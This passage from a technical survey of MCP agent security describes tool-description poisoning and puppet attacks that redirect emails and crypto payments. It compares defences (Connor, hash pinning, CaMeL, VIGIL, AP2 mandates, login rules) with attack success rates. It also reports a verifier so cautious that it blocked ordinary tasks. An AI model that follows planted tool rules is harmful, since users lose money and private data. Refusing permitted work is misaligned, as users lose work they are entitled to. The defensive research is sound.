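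Zhao and colleagues also found that the host's system prompt, which the model reads before any tool runs, can affect whether an attack succeeds. Their server with poisoned tool metadata succeeded in all 15 trials against GPT-4o in a simple open-source host, but in none against GPT-4o in Cursor. When they gave the simple host Cursor's system prompt, the attack succeeded in only one of 15 trials (6.7%). However, the same attack succeeded every time against Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 in Cursor, so the prompt did little to protect those models.

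### A detector that runs the server

Huang and colleagues built 114 malicious servers by combining 19 attack routes with six goals, such as stealing data, encrypting files for ransom and installing a backdoor. They left attacks between servers for future work. Some of their servers still resemble a puppet server, because their malicious text makes the agent misuse tools built into the host, such as its command line.

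When this text was in a tool description, the attack succeeded in 40% to 66.7% of trials in Cursor, depending on the model. It never succeeded in Claude Desktop, even with two of the same models. The test doesn't show which feature of Claude Desktop accounts for the difference.

The researchers then built a detector, Connor, that compares what a server does with what it claims to do:

1. Connor checks the command that starts the server for malicious operations.
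2. A language model reads each tool's description and schema, and separates the tool's stated purpose from any planted instructions.
3. Connor writes ordinary requests that fit this purpose, and an agent carries them out in a simulated host with 13 built-in tools.
4. After each step, a language model compares the behaviour of the agent and the server's code with the stated purpose. It allows the step, issues a warning or blocks it.

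The agent in the simulation runs on Claude Sonnet 4. Huang and colleagues chose this model because their attacks succeeded against it most often, so it is more likely to trigger any attack a server contains.

They tested Connor and three existing scanners on 134 malicious servers (114 of their own and 20 from other researchers) and 130 harmless ones. They also scanned 1,672 servers from public marketplaces. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published results.

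| Scanner | Malicious servers flagged | Harmless servers flagged | Alerts on 1,672 marketplace servers | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor | 91.1% | 1.5% | 9 | 2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 91.0% | 21% | 165 | 2 |
| Ant Group's MCPScan | 69.4% | 24% | 577 | 2 |
| Invariant's MCP-Scan | 58.2% | 39% | 212 | 0 |

Connor detected about as many malicious servers as AI-Infra-Guard but raised far fewer false alarms. MCP-Scan seems to have done much better here than in the test by Zhao and colleagues, but that test required the scanner to identify the attack, while Huang and colleagues accepted any security alert. Since MCP-Scan also flagged 39% of the harmless servers, some of its alerts on malicious servers may have had little to do with the attack. Its false alarms came partly from suspicious keywords and partly from data leaks that were possible in theory but never happened.

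A list of the threats a scanner covers is a poor substitute for such tests. Shen and colleagues checked five security tools against their catalogue of 38 threats and found that each covered two to four. AI-Infra-Guard covered the fewest, yet it detected more malicious servers than the other two existing scanners in Huang's test.

Of the 12 servers Connor missed, nine came from other researchers and three were among the team's own 114. Thirty of those 114 did their harm through the host's built-in tools, as a puppet attack does, so Connor must have detected at least 27 of the 30.

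But these servers were easier to recognise than a typical puppet server. Their goals included ransomware and backdoors, which look wrong whatever the user asked for, while an email to a wrong address looks like any other email. Connor also runs one server at a time and makes requests that suit that server's tools. It would test Invariant's adding tool by requesting sums, and the simulated host has no separate email server for the tool's false rule to affect.

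Huang and colleagues acknowledge that Connor can miss instructions that the simulation doesn't trigger, which explains some of its misses. Connor also depends heavily on code analysis, and its detection rate fell from 91.1% to 28.4% without that component. The researchers suggest placing Connor between a real host and its servers, where it could follow a whole conversation, but their tests use the simulated host.

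### Why most alerts are false

Malicious servers are probably rare, which makes even a good scanner's alerts unreliable. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 servers, of which 10 are malicious, and a scanner detects 90% of malicious servers and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It would flag 9 malicious servers and about 50 harmless ones.

- Of the 10 malicious servers, it flags 9 and misses 1.
- Of the 990 harmless servers, it flags 49.5 on average, or about 50.
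- Of about 59 alerts, 9 are correct, which is 15%.

The scanner correctly clears 95% of the harmless servers, but there are so many of them that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the real attacks. For half of its alerts to be correct, it could flag only 9 harmless servers, a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. If only one server in the marketplace were malicious, a scanner with the original 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50 false alerts and might still miss the malicious server.

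The marketplace scan shows the same effect. In the laboratory, where about half the servers were malicious, 98.4% of Connor's alerts were correct. On the marketplaces, only two of its nine alerts were correct, because very few servers there were malicious. Connor was no less accurate on the marketplaces, where it wrongly flagged 0.4% of the servers, compared with 1.5% of the harmless ones in the laboratory.

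Neither of the two malicious servers was a puppet server. One offered to read PDF files but contained hidden code that gave an attacker remote access to the computer. The other kept a to-do list. Its output made the agent call a second tool on the same server, supposedly to diagnose an error, and that tool's code stole cryptocurrency wallet files.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the other scanners. Huang and colleagues describe a manual check of the servers that Connor flagged, but not of the hundreds that only other scanners flagged. Some of those supposed false alarms could be attacks that Connor missed.

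False alarms take time to review. A marketplace can have experts check 59 alerts, but a user who just wants to connect a server will probably dismiss a warning if the last few were wrong.

### Pinning an approved description

With pinning, the host only has to check whether a tool's description is still the one the user approved, so it doesn't need to determine whether the description is malicious.

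The check uses a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and it is practically impossible to find a different text that matches it. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters for a text of any length. Suppose a tool's approved description is the sentence that programmers often use for tests, and the server later changes one word or adds a full stop:

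| Description | Start of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb3 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | e4c4d8f3 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25 |

When the user approves a tool, the host stores a hash of its description. Each time the host fetches the tool list again, it calculates a new hash and compares the two. If the server has changed even one letter, the hashes differ, and the host asks the user to approve the tool again. The host also needs to store the original text to show the user what changed, since it can't recover the text from the hash.

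The host must keep the new description out of the model's context until the user decides whether to accept it. Blocking calls to the changed tool isn't enough, because a puppet attack works even if the model never calls that tool. In the WhatsApp demonstration, this kind of pinning would have caught the switch at the second launch, before the model read the false rule.

The hash has to cover everything the model reads about the tool, including its name and schema. *Exposed by Design* uses a narrower check. It fetches a server's tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after a tool call, and compares each tool's name and a hash of its schema. If that hash leaves out the tool's description, the check would miss a false rule added there. Even if the hash included the description, the check would have missed the WhatsApp attack, because that server changed its description between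 launches, not during a session.

The full stop in the last row changes the hash as completely as a new word does, so a host can't tell from the hash whether a developer has corrected a typo or an attacker has added a rule about payments. The host also has to ask the user to approve every legitimate update, and the user may approve it without reading it.

Pinning misses a description that was malicious when the user first approved it. In Invariant's email experiment, the host would have stored the hash of the malicious text and found a match at every launch.

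Pinning a tool's description also misses changes outside the description, such as the extra line of code in postmark-mcp. Pinning the code would have caught that change, but this only works when the user's computer can check the server's code. Tool results are different each time, so there is no approved version to compare them with.

A host can combine the two defences by scanning each description before the first approval and again whenever the hash changes. A slow model-based scan would then run only on new text. The host is a good place to scan because it receives exactly what the model will read, whereas a marketplace might see a different version. *MCP-DPT*, which maps existing defences onto the parts of an MCP system, found that most of them concentrate on tools and leave gaps in the host. If the first scan misses a false rule, the host will keep accepting that rule for as long as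 the hash stays the same.

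## Checking a payment against what the user asked for

If a false rule gets past scanning and pinning, the host can next catch it when the agent proposes a payment. The call contains the attacker's address, which the host can compare with the user's request.

In the earlier cryptocurrency example, the user asks the agent to send 1 ETH to address A, but the false privacy-proxy rule leads the agent to propose sending it to address B.

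The host has both the user's message and the proposed call. The wallet has only the call, so it can enforce rules the user set earlier but can't check the call against what the user has just asked for.

### A confirmation screen built from the call

The host can pause the call and ask the user to confirm it. The confirmation screen must show the amount and address from the call itself. If the model is following the false rule, its summary might describe the payment as going to A through a proxy, and a user who reads only that summary would probably approve it.

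Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires a screen of this kind. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has the user approve purchases on a "Trusted Surface", which must run on ordinary code without a language model.

In the example, the screen shows a payment of 1 ETH to B, and a user who compares B with A will cancel it. The host can help by showing the address from the user's message next to the one in the call and marking the difference. Without that help, users who approve requests out of habit, like many in Song's study, would probably miss the difference.

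What the screen shows also has to match what the wallet receives. In *Beyond the Mandate*, a security analysis of AP2, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) describe a threat in which the user sees one set of details and signs another. Their remedy is to sign only the exact data that the screen displayed. They also describe a hijacked screen, where the user approves a decoy while the real payment goes through underneath.

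Confirming each payment is a small burden for a user who makes a few a week, but it means the agent cannot pay for anything while the user is away.

### Recipient lists and spending limits

A wallet can keep a list of approved addresses and reject payments to any other. If A is on the list and B isn't, the wallet rejects the transfer to B, even if the model followed the false rule.

A spending limit can't block the transfer to B without also blocking the transfer to A, because the amount is the same. With a limit of 1 ETH per payment, the transfer to B goes through. With a limit of 0.5 ETH, the wallet would reject both transfers. A limit does cap the loss, though. If the wallet allows 2 ETH a day, the attacker can't take more than that before the next day.

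Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested both kinds of rule. They collected purchases in which a false claim in a merchant's text had misled a shopping agent, using 27 models. They then ran the recipient and amount checks from AP2's developer kit on the results:

- The list of allowed recipients rejected all 634 payments that the agent had redirected to the attacker.
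- A limit set at the requested price rejected all 534 purchases with an inflated price. The displayed price was $349 and the agent would have paid $401.35.
- The same limit accepted all 597 purchases with an unrequested extra item, because the total hadn't changed.
- A tight limit rejected all 567 purchases in which the agent had switched to a more expensive product, but a generous budget for that type of product let them through.

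There were 24 redirection scenarios, so if each model faced each one once, about 98% of the attempts to redirect a payment worked without the check. The list's perfect score is less surprising, since the attacker's address wasn't on it. The test shows that the check works as written, but not that real users would keep accurate lists. The check looks only at the address, so it makes no difference that the false claims were in product listings rather than tool descriptions.

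The list fails if B is already on it, for example because the attacker runs a shop that the user has paid before. It also fails if the agent can edit it, because a false rule could make the agent add B before paying. The user therefore has to make any changes to the list or to spending limits in the wallet itself, through a screen the agent can't operate.

The main drawback is an extra step before the first payment to anyone new. That hardly matters for rent or a regular supplier, but it makes an agent much less useful for buying from unfamiliar shops.

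### Where did the address come from?

The host can apply a stricter rule than the wallet because it has the user's message. The recipient's address has to come from that message or from a contact the user saved:

```
if the user's request contains an address:
    expected = that address
else if the request names a saved contact:
    expected = the contact's address
else:
    expected = none

before transfer(amount, recipient):
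    if recipient == expected:
        allow
    else:
        block, and show the user the source of the recipient
```

For the request to send 1 ETH to A, the expected address is A. The agent proposes B, which doesn't match, so the host blocks the transfer. If the user had written "Anna" instead, the host would look up Anna's address in the saved contacts. The payment would have to go to that address, not just to any saved contact, because otherwise the agent could pay Ben when the user had asked it to pay Anna.

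Ordinary code has to make this comparison, using the host's own records, because the model can't reliably report where B came from.

When the host blocks a payment, it can search the conversation, tool results and tool descriptions for the address. In the example, it would find B in the description of the privacy-proxy tool. The user would then learn that the address is wrong and which server to remove.

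Some wrong payments would still get through. If the user copies B from a fake website into the request, the host will treat it as the user's choice. If another tool can edit the contacts, an attacker could change Anna's address before the user asks for a payment. The rule also covers only the recipient, so a transfer to A would pass even if it were for the wrong amount, such as 10 ETH, or on the wrong blockchain network. The host would have to check the amount and network against the request too.

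The rule also blocks many legitimate payments. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email. The address is in the email, not in the request or the contacts, so the host stops the payment. It could then show the confirmation screen with the source of the address and let the user decide. The user would see fewer prompts than if every payment needed confirmation, and each prompt would include a specific reason to look closely.

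Aviv and colleagues apply a similar principle to spending limits. In their proposal, text from a merchant or a tool stays labeled with its origin. The agent can use that text to learn a price or a fee, but not to justify raising the user's limit or removing a restriction on who gets paid.

### Loading only the tools a payment needs

The host can also keep the attacker's text away from the model. If the host loads only the wallet and the user's contacts for a payment, the model never receives the rule about B, so the rule can't lead it to propose B instead of A.

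If a language model selects the tools for a payment after reading every description, an attacker can write in the malicious tool's description that all transfers require it, and the model may select it. The user or the host's developer can avoid this problem by choosing a fixed set of tools for payments. The host also has to start the payment in a fresh context, because descriptions from an earlier task might still be in the old one.

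The selection has to identify the server as well as the tool's name. In one of Aviv's demonstrations, a competitor registers a tool with almost the same name as a shop's pricing tool. Some of the shopping agent's requests then go to the competitor, which learns the details of live transactions. Aviv and colleagues recommend tying each tool to one server at the start of a session.

Loading fewer tools doesn't help if the wallet's own description is malicious, or if a false instruction arrives later in a tool's result. It also limits what the agent can do. An agent with only a wallet and contacts can't read an invoice, and the user may not know beforehand which tools a longer task will need.

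### CaMeL: planning before reading untrusted data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds provenance into the whole agent. It divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is a program that runs code:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see the data that tools return.
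2. The interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from.
3. If the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as the address on an invoice, a quarantined model extracts it. This model can't call tools.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their sources against a security policy.

If the user asks the agent to send 1 ETH to A, the plan is a single line that transfers 1 ETH to A. A web page or tool result that mentions B can't change this plan, because the privileged model finishes writing it before the agent reads either one. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the system labels the address with the email it came from, so the policy can block the payment or require confirmation.

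*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a separate paper on using the design in companies, describes these checks as more fine-grained than a sandbox's because they depend on where the data came from. It also criticises the use of Python because the language's flexible handling of types and errors makes it hard to prove where information can flow.

A malicious tool description is a harder case than a malicious web page. The privileged model can't plan a call to the wallet without knowing the tool's name and arguments, so some information about tools has to reach the trusted side. If the host passes on the full descriptions of all connected tools, the rule about B comes with them:

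1. The privileged model reads the request to pay A and the rule that all transfers go through B.
2. It writes a plan to send 1 ETH to B.
3. The interpreter finds B in the plan itself. If it assumes that everything in the plan came from the user, it labels B as the user's value.
4. The policy allows recipients chosen by the user, so the payment goes through.

In this case, the provenance check would make matters worse in one respect, because the record would show that the user supplied the attacker's address.

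*VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that tool descriptions can get in this way. Lin and colleagues tested CaMeL with two models, Qwen3-max and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Instructions hidden in ordinary data, such as emails, succeeded in none of 949 cases. Direct orders in tool descriptions succeeded in about 45% of cases with each model. Lin and colleagues attribute this to contamination of the context in which CaMeL makes its plan. The result applies to their set-up, though, and doesn't establish whether CaMeL's designers meant to treat tool descriptions as trusted.

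Two changes would close this route. The host could give the privileged model only tool definitions that the user or the host's developer has written or checked, and keep the servers' own text on the untrusted side. This is practical for a wallet but not for thousands of community servers, and the planner would lose the useful advice in honest descriptions. The interpreter could also label an address as the user's only if it appears in the request or belongs to the contact named there, as in the pseudocode above, instead of treating values in the plan as the user's by default. B would then fail the check even if the planner had followed the false rule.

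### VIGIL: checking an action before it takes effect

CaMeL's plan is fixed before any tool runs, so the agent can't easily adapt if a tool fails. Lin and colleagues designed VIGIL to let the agent try alternatives while still checking each action before it takes effect. It uses language models in several roles:

1. The first turns the user's request, and nothing else, into a sequence of steps and a list of limits that the agent must not cross.
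2. Another rewrites tool descriptions and results. It keeps the facts about what a tool does and deletes commands, urgent warnings and suggested values for arguments.
3. A third proposes one or more ways to carry out the next step.
4. A verifier compares each proposal with the limits and asks whether the request really requires it. If the verifier rejects a proposal, the agent looks for another.

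In the example, the limits should include a payment of 1 ETH to A. The rewriting step would probably delete the sentence about B. If it didn't, the verifier should still reject a transfer to B because it contradicts the request. Neither outcome is certain, because a language model makes both decisions. Comparing the two addresses in ordinary code is simpler and more reliable when the user has typed out the recipient. VIGIL's approach is more useful for requests that don't reduce to an exact value, such as booking a suitable hotel.

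Lin and colleagues also built a benchmark with 496 tools and 959 attacks, 537 of them in tool descriptions. They tested VIGIL alongside CaMeL and a tool filter, which limits the agent to tools selected from the initial request. Each cell gives the result for Qwen3-max, then for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| | No defence | Tool filter | CaMeL | VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: description gives a direct order | 88.5% / 64.9% | 49.4% / 40.2% | 44.8% / 46.0% | 16.1% / 23.0% |
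| Attack success: description invents a required step | 71.2% / 69.6% | 0.5% / 1.1% | 20.1% / 16.3% | 1.1% / 1.6% |
| Attack success: description promises a better tool | 65.4% / 54.2% | 22.4% / 22.9% | 25.1% / 37.4% | 24.0% / 38.0% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 79.6% / 65.3% | 45.9% / 49.0% | 46.8% / 30.8% | 74.5% / 40.8% |

VIGIL was the best of the three against direct orders, but it still failed in about one case in six with Qwen3-max and almost one in four with Gemini. It did no better than CaMeL against tools that promised to be faster or more convenient. In those attacks, the agent picks the attacker's tool for a job the user wants done, so the action looks consistent with the request.

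The tool filter stopped nearly all the invented steps, presumably because it didn't load the extra tools they required. It was much weaker against direct orders. In the published payment example, the order is in the description of the payment tool itself, which a filter has to keep.

That example is therefore not a puppet attack. In the benchmark's closest match, a file-reading tool returns a fake error message with an instruction to pay the attacker's account. VIGIL reduced the success rate of such error-message attacks from 67.3% to 3.3% with Qwen3-max and from 48.7% to 2.7% with Gemini. CaMeL stopped all of them. But the false instruction arrives in a tool's result, so these figures don't show how well either defence would work against the rule about B.

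Tests of VIGIL's individual parts suggest that the verifier matters most. Removing it raised the overall success rate of tool attacks from 8.1% to 45.1%, while removing the rewriting step raised the rate to 24.2%. Lin and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks, and the instructions for the rewriting step mention many of the phrases their attacks use, so VIGIL might do worse on attacks other people wrote.

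VIGIL's effect on usefulness depends heavily on the model. With Qwen3-max, it lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by five percentage points. With Gemini, the rate fell by almost 25 points, which Lin and colleagues attribute to an overly cautious verifier. CaMeL lowered the rate by about 33 and 34 points with the two models. Louck and colleagues, citing the original CaMeL paper, report a loss of only several points. The benchmark Lin and colleagues used probably accounts for some of the difference, because its tools fail at random and CaMeL's fixed plan can't adjust.

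When attacked, the agent with VIGIL both resisted the attack and finished the user's task in only 27.5% of cases with Qwen3-max and 18.5% with Gemini. A failed payment is much better than a payment to B, but the user still has to pay A some other way.

### Signed payment mandates

AP2 uses digital signatures to prove what the user authorised. It covers purchases rather than plain transfers, so suppose that address A belongs to a shop that sells a product for 1 ETH.

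The protocol has two kinds of mandate, which is a signed authorisation. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers how much the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Each has an open form, which sets limits for a future purchase, and a closed form, which authorises one specific purchase. Who signs them depends on whether the user is present:

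| | User present | User absent |
|---|---|---|
| The shop signs | The finished checkout | The finished checkout |
| The user signs | Closed mandates for that checkout | Open mandates with limits |
| The agent signs | Neither mandate | Closed mandates within those limits |
| When the recipient is fixed | When the user approves the purchase | Before the agent shops, but only if the limits name the allowed recipients |

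The user's signature can also come from a key held by the agent's provider, if the companies that check the mandate trust that provider.

When the user is present, the agent chooses the shop and fills in the mandates before the user sees them. If it has chosen a shop at address B, it presents a purchase from B, and the owner of B signs the checkout. If the user then approves, every signature is valid. The user has the same protection as with any confirmation screen.

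If the user is absent and the open mandate allows payments only to A, the companies that check the mandate will reject a payment to B. If the mandate sets only a limit of 1 ETH, they will accept the payment to B.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and that every agent is a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the limits in its mandates to contain the damage from an agent's wrong choices, so those limits have to be correct.

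Aviv and colleagues show how an attacker could corrupt them. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera that costs no more than $50. The merchant claims in its text that the purchase may need up to $80 of headroom, and its pricing tool returns that range with no recipient. The shopping agent copies the range into the open mandate without restricting who gets paid. A second agent should object but doesn't, because an earlier update made its instructions too lenient. The user sees the $80 described as headroom and signs, and the merchant later charges $80 for the same camera.

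The researchers propose having fixed code, rather than a model, compare the mandate with the user's request. The screen would show the exact maximum and warn the user if the mandate doesn't restrict the recipient. The code would reject any amount above the limit the user set.

Louck and colleagues found a similar gap in AP2's sample code. The sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves the list of limits empty, and the checking code accepts an empty list. The sample agent for purchases with the user absent does fill in allowed recipients and an amount.

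*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta, 2026) reports the first published security test of AP2, a small one. The researchers built a shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for basketball shoes. When they hid an instruction in a product's description, the agent ranked that product first in all ten trials. The mandates remained valid throughout, even in the six trials where the choice clearly contradicted what the user wanted.

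Louck and colleagues ran a larger test on version 0.2. In 56% of 50 trials, instructions in a merchant's text led to a signed purchase with an extra item, a changed price or a wrong total. The first wording of the attack succeeded only 14% of the time, and they reworded it twice to reach 56%, so the higher figure applies to an attacker who keeps refining the attack. In another test, with a newer model, the text made a false claim, such as that the cheaper product had been discontinued, but gave no instructions. The agent recommended the more expensive product in 73.3% of 90 trials.

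The three researchers also propose a defence that compares the signed purchase with what the shop displayed. It rejects extra items, changed prices and any recipient other than the shop that offered the product. It would stop the payment if the user picked a product from the shop at A and the agent tried to pay B. But it accepted all 68 purchases in which a false claim had led the agent to a more expensive product, because the product and price matched the listing.

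For those cases, Louck and colleagues have the agent ask the user before it buys anything more expensive than the cheapest suitable product. This check flagged all 68. It also interrupted all 16 harmless requests in which the user wanted the more expensive product but had stated no budget, and none of the eight with a budget. Setting a budget avoids needless questions, but the user still has to read the ones that appear.

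In all these purchase tests, the false text came from merchants or users, not from another tool's description. Aviv and colleagues include poisoned tool descriptions among their 48 threats to AP2, but not among the eight they rate as high risk. The companies that check a mandate see only the mandate and not the text the agent read, so the source of a wrong address makes no difference to their check.

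Signed mandates can also be used as evidence in a dispute. If the user overlooked the wrong address on the confirmation screen, the signed mandate would show that they had approved a payment to B.

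## What MCP and official guidance say about trust between servers

A host can pin tool descriptions, check where a payment address came from and load only the servers a task needs. MCP leaves these choices to the host's developer. Its strictest rules cover logins, and a puppet attack doesn't break those rules.

### Must and should

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) uses "MUST" for requirements and "SHOULD" for recommendations that a developer may have good reason to ignore. The words have this force only in capital letters, so a host that ignores a lower-case "must" can still comply with the standard.

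Capitalization matters for the rules on consent. The overview says hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", with "must" in lower case, and a later draft from Model Context Protocol keeps the wording. The July 2026 page on tools uses capitals, but only to recommend that a person always be able to refuse a call.

| Subject | What the specification asks of the host | Binding? |
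|---|---|---|
| Tool annotations | Treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Yes (MUST) |
| Tool descriptions | Consider "descriptions of tool behavior" untrusted unless the server is trusted | No (lower-case "should") |
| Consent | Let a person refuse a call, and ask for confirmation | No (SHOULD) |
| A call's arguments | Show them to the user before sending the call | No (SHOULD) |
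| Isolation | Keep servers from reading the whole conversation or seeing into each other | No (a design principle) |
| Access tokens | Request each one for a named server | Yes (MUST) |

Annotations are optional labels that describe a tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data. A host can easily treat them as untrusted by asking the user for approval even when an unknown server labels its tool read-only.

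The rule has an exception for trusted servers. In a post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) leaves each client (the part of a host that connects to one server) to decide how much weight to give a label. A host might trust every server the user has approved, which in a puppet attack includes the attacker's server.

It isn't clear whether the weaker rule about "descriptions of tool behavior" covers the ordinary description field or only annotations. Even if it covers both, a host would have trouble following it for descriptions, because the host can ignore an annotation but the model has to read the description to use the tool. The host could try to stop one server's description from affecting another server's tools, but the specification doesn't define such a limit. Its tools page advises clients to check tool results before the model reads them, but doesn't give the same advice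 for descriptions.

For servers that connect over the web, the July revision of the Model Context Protocol requires clients to leave out any tool whose definition contains certain malformed labels, so the model never reads about that tool. The check covers only format, so the false rule about email would pass it.

The same revision forbids a server from changing its tool list as a side effect of another request. But a malicious server can ignore the ban, and ordinary updates are allowed, so the host still needs pinning.

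When a host offers to install a local server with one click, Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* requires it to show the exact, full start-up command and wait for the user's approval. The specification doesn't require hosts to let users see all of a tool call's arguments. Such a rule would have made the private chats in the WhatsApp demonstration visible to the user.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) overview states that MCP "cannot enforce" its safety principles at the protocol level. The protocol defines the messages between hosts and servers, and no message can prove that a user read and understood a dialog. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes the July revision as shifting critical security responsibilities to developers and platform operators. As a result, a host can comply with MCP whether it asks the user about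 every payment or none.

### The limits of isolation

Isolation limits what a server can receive. Each server has its own connection to the host, so a malicious weather server can't use its connection to read the user's email or watch calls to their wallet.

But isolation doesn't limit what a server's text does once the model reads it. The Model Context Protocol's architecture page makes the host responsible for both enforcing the boundaries between servers and combining the context they supply. These duties are in tension because the model reads the servers' descriptions together even though their connections stay separate.

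The security company Trail of Bits analysed this gap in April 2025 and called it "line jumping", because the malicious text takes effect before the user approves any tool call. *Jumping the line* describes a malicious tool whose description falsely claims that the user's operating system needs a prefix on every command. The prefix lets every account on the computer read and change files in the user's home folder.

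The description tells the model to call the malicious tool for some questions. For others, such as how much disk space is free, the model only has to follow the rule. The second case is a puppet attack in the strict sense, because the altered command runs through another tool. Trail of Bits reports that the hosts and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the rule, but it doesn't say how many trials it ran.

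Trail of Bits argues that the attack gets around two of MCP's protections. Asking the user to approve each call is supposed to keep a tool from doing harm before then, but the tool's description influences the model as soon as the host loads it. Isolating servers from each other is supposed to contain a compromised one, but the model carries the attacker's instruction to the others.

The second argument depends on a stronger promise than the one in the July 2026 architecture page. That page gives the host control over interactions between servers and presents making servers easy to combine as a goal. It doesn't explain how a host should distinguish harmful interactions from useful ones, such as a calendar tool's hint that a contacts tool can supply addresses.

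The user may still see the altered command before it runs. Trail of Bits doubts that this helps much, because people often ask an assistant about things they don't know well. Someone who has to ask how to check disk space probably won't notice an unnecessary addition to the command.

Trail of Bits recommends reviewing descriptions, scanning them and watching for changes. It also recommends turning off servers the user doesn't currently need. This works even if no one can tell which server is malicious, because it reduces the number of ways one server can affect another.

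### Five approvals, twenty pairs

A user who connects five servers makes five trust decisions. But each server's text can influence how the agent uses the other four servers' tools, which makes 5 × 4 = 20 possible paths of influence. Each direction counts separately because an addition tool that makes the agent redirect email is a different problem from an email tool that makes it change a sum.

*n* servers form *n* × (*n* − 1) pairs. For illustration, the last column below assumes that one server in 100 is malicious and that the user picks servers at random.

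| Servers | Approvals | Directed pairs | Chance of at least one malicious server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 4.9% |
| 6 | 6 | 30 | 5.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 90 | 9.6% |

Adding a sixth server takes one more approval but creates ten new pairs in which one server's text can influence another's tools. The new server's text can influence the tools of the other five, and their text can influence its tools. The usual approval prompts don't cover these relationships. A user can approve a server that adds numbers, for example, without deciding whether its text should be able to influence the email tools.

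The number of pairs is a count of possible routes and doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. If one of the five servers is malicious, it can try to influence the other four. Only those four of the 20 pairs involve its text affecting an honest server's tools, but the user doesn't know which four they are. In the small test by Zong and colleagues, adding servers made little difference.

The harm also depends on what the tools can do. Suppose the five servers provide weather forecasts, a calendar, web pages, email and a wallet. Eight of the 20 pairs lead to email or the wallet, where a wrong argument can leak private data or lose money. If the user turns off the weather and calendar servers, six pairs remain, and four of them lead to email or the wallet.

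Attackers can also use tools that look harmless. A tool that only opens web pages, for example, can send private text to an attacker's site as part of a page's address. *Mind Your Server* (2025) studies attacks that take over a series of tool calls. These attacks start from outside data, so they don't need a malicious tool description. The paper warns that once the first prompt has triggered a tool, later actions may run without user oversight.

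For example, text on a web page could make the agent read a private file through one server and email it through another. Five servers can be combined into 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 different sequences of three. Many would be useless to an attacker, but a user who considers each server by itself will miss the dangerous ones.

### What the login rules fix

A typical MCP set-up involves more than a user and one application (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*), and its parts may belong to different organisations. Each part has to check who is calling it and what that caller may do. MCP's authorisation rules cover these checks and have become much stricter since 2024. The history below is based on the specification and on *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026).

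| Revision | Change | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorisation rules | Nothing, since developers had to devise their own |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Gives hosts and servers a common way to handle logins |
| June 2025 | Access tokens tied to a particular server | Stops a malicious server from obtaining tokens meant for other services |
| November 2025 | A host can identify itself with a document at a web address | Lets a login service check which domain the host claims to belong to |
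| July 2026 | Hosts check which login service sent a response and keep each service's credentials separate | Makes it harder for an attacker's login service to obtain an honest service's codes or tokens |

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application gets a token and sends it with each request.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the host to name the server it wants a token for, and requires a server to reject any token that wasn't meant for it. If the user logs in to a malicious weather server, that server receives a token, but the email server won't accept it. A server also must not pass the host's token on to another service, because the other service might assume that the first server had already checked the request.

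The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol addresses a different attack, in which the attacker runs one of the login services that a host uses and tries to make the host send it a login code from an honest service. The revision requires the host to check the sender's identity if the login response includes it. But it only recommends that login services include it, so the check doesn't protect users of an honest service that leaves it out.

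None of this stops the redirected email. With every login rule in force, the attack runs as follows:

1. The user logs in, and the host receives a token that works only for the email server.
2. The user asks the agent to email Anna. The model reads the adding tool's false rule and writes a call with the attacker's address.
3. The host sends the call to the email server with the correct token.
4. The email server checks that the token is valid, that it was meant for this server and that it allows sending email. All three checks pass, and the server sends the message.

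The attacker never needs the token. The trusted server receives an authorised call from the right agent, and the token contains no information about who chose the address.

Narrower permissions can prevent some puppet attacks. MCP's *Security Best Practices* recommends giving the host only low-risk permissions at first and requesting more when an operation needs them. If the user has only let the agent read email, a false rule can't make it send a message without a new request for permission. This helps against hijacking, where the attacker needs an action the user didn't ask for, but not when the user wants to send an email and only the recipient is wrong, because the user's own task requires permission to send.

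A similar limit applies to basket numbers and other identifiers that a server uses to track a task. The server should check that a basket belongs to the calling user, which protects against someone who has stolen or guessed the number. But the check still passes if a false rule makes the agent put an item in the wrong basket and that basket belongs to the same user.

Servers also have to validate the arguments they receive. In an Internet-Draft on MCP security, Mohiuddin argues that servers must treat every argument as untrusted, since prompt injection can influence the model that wrote it. (An Internet-Draft is a proposal with no official standing by itself.) Validation works well if the agent passes on the address of a private service on the company's network, because the server can recognise and reject such addresses. But an email server can't tell the attacker's address from Anna's this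 way.

*Security Best Practices* has no section on descriptions from one server that change how the model uses another server's tool.

### Advice from the NSA, OWASP and Chrome

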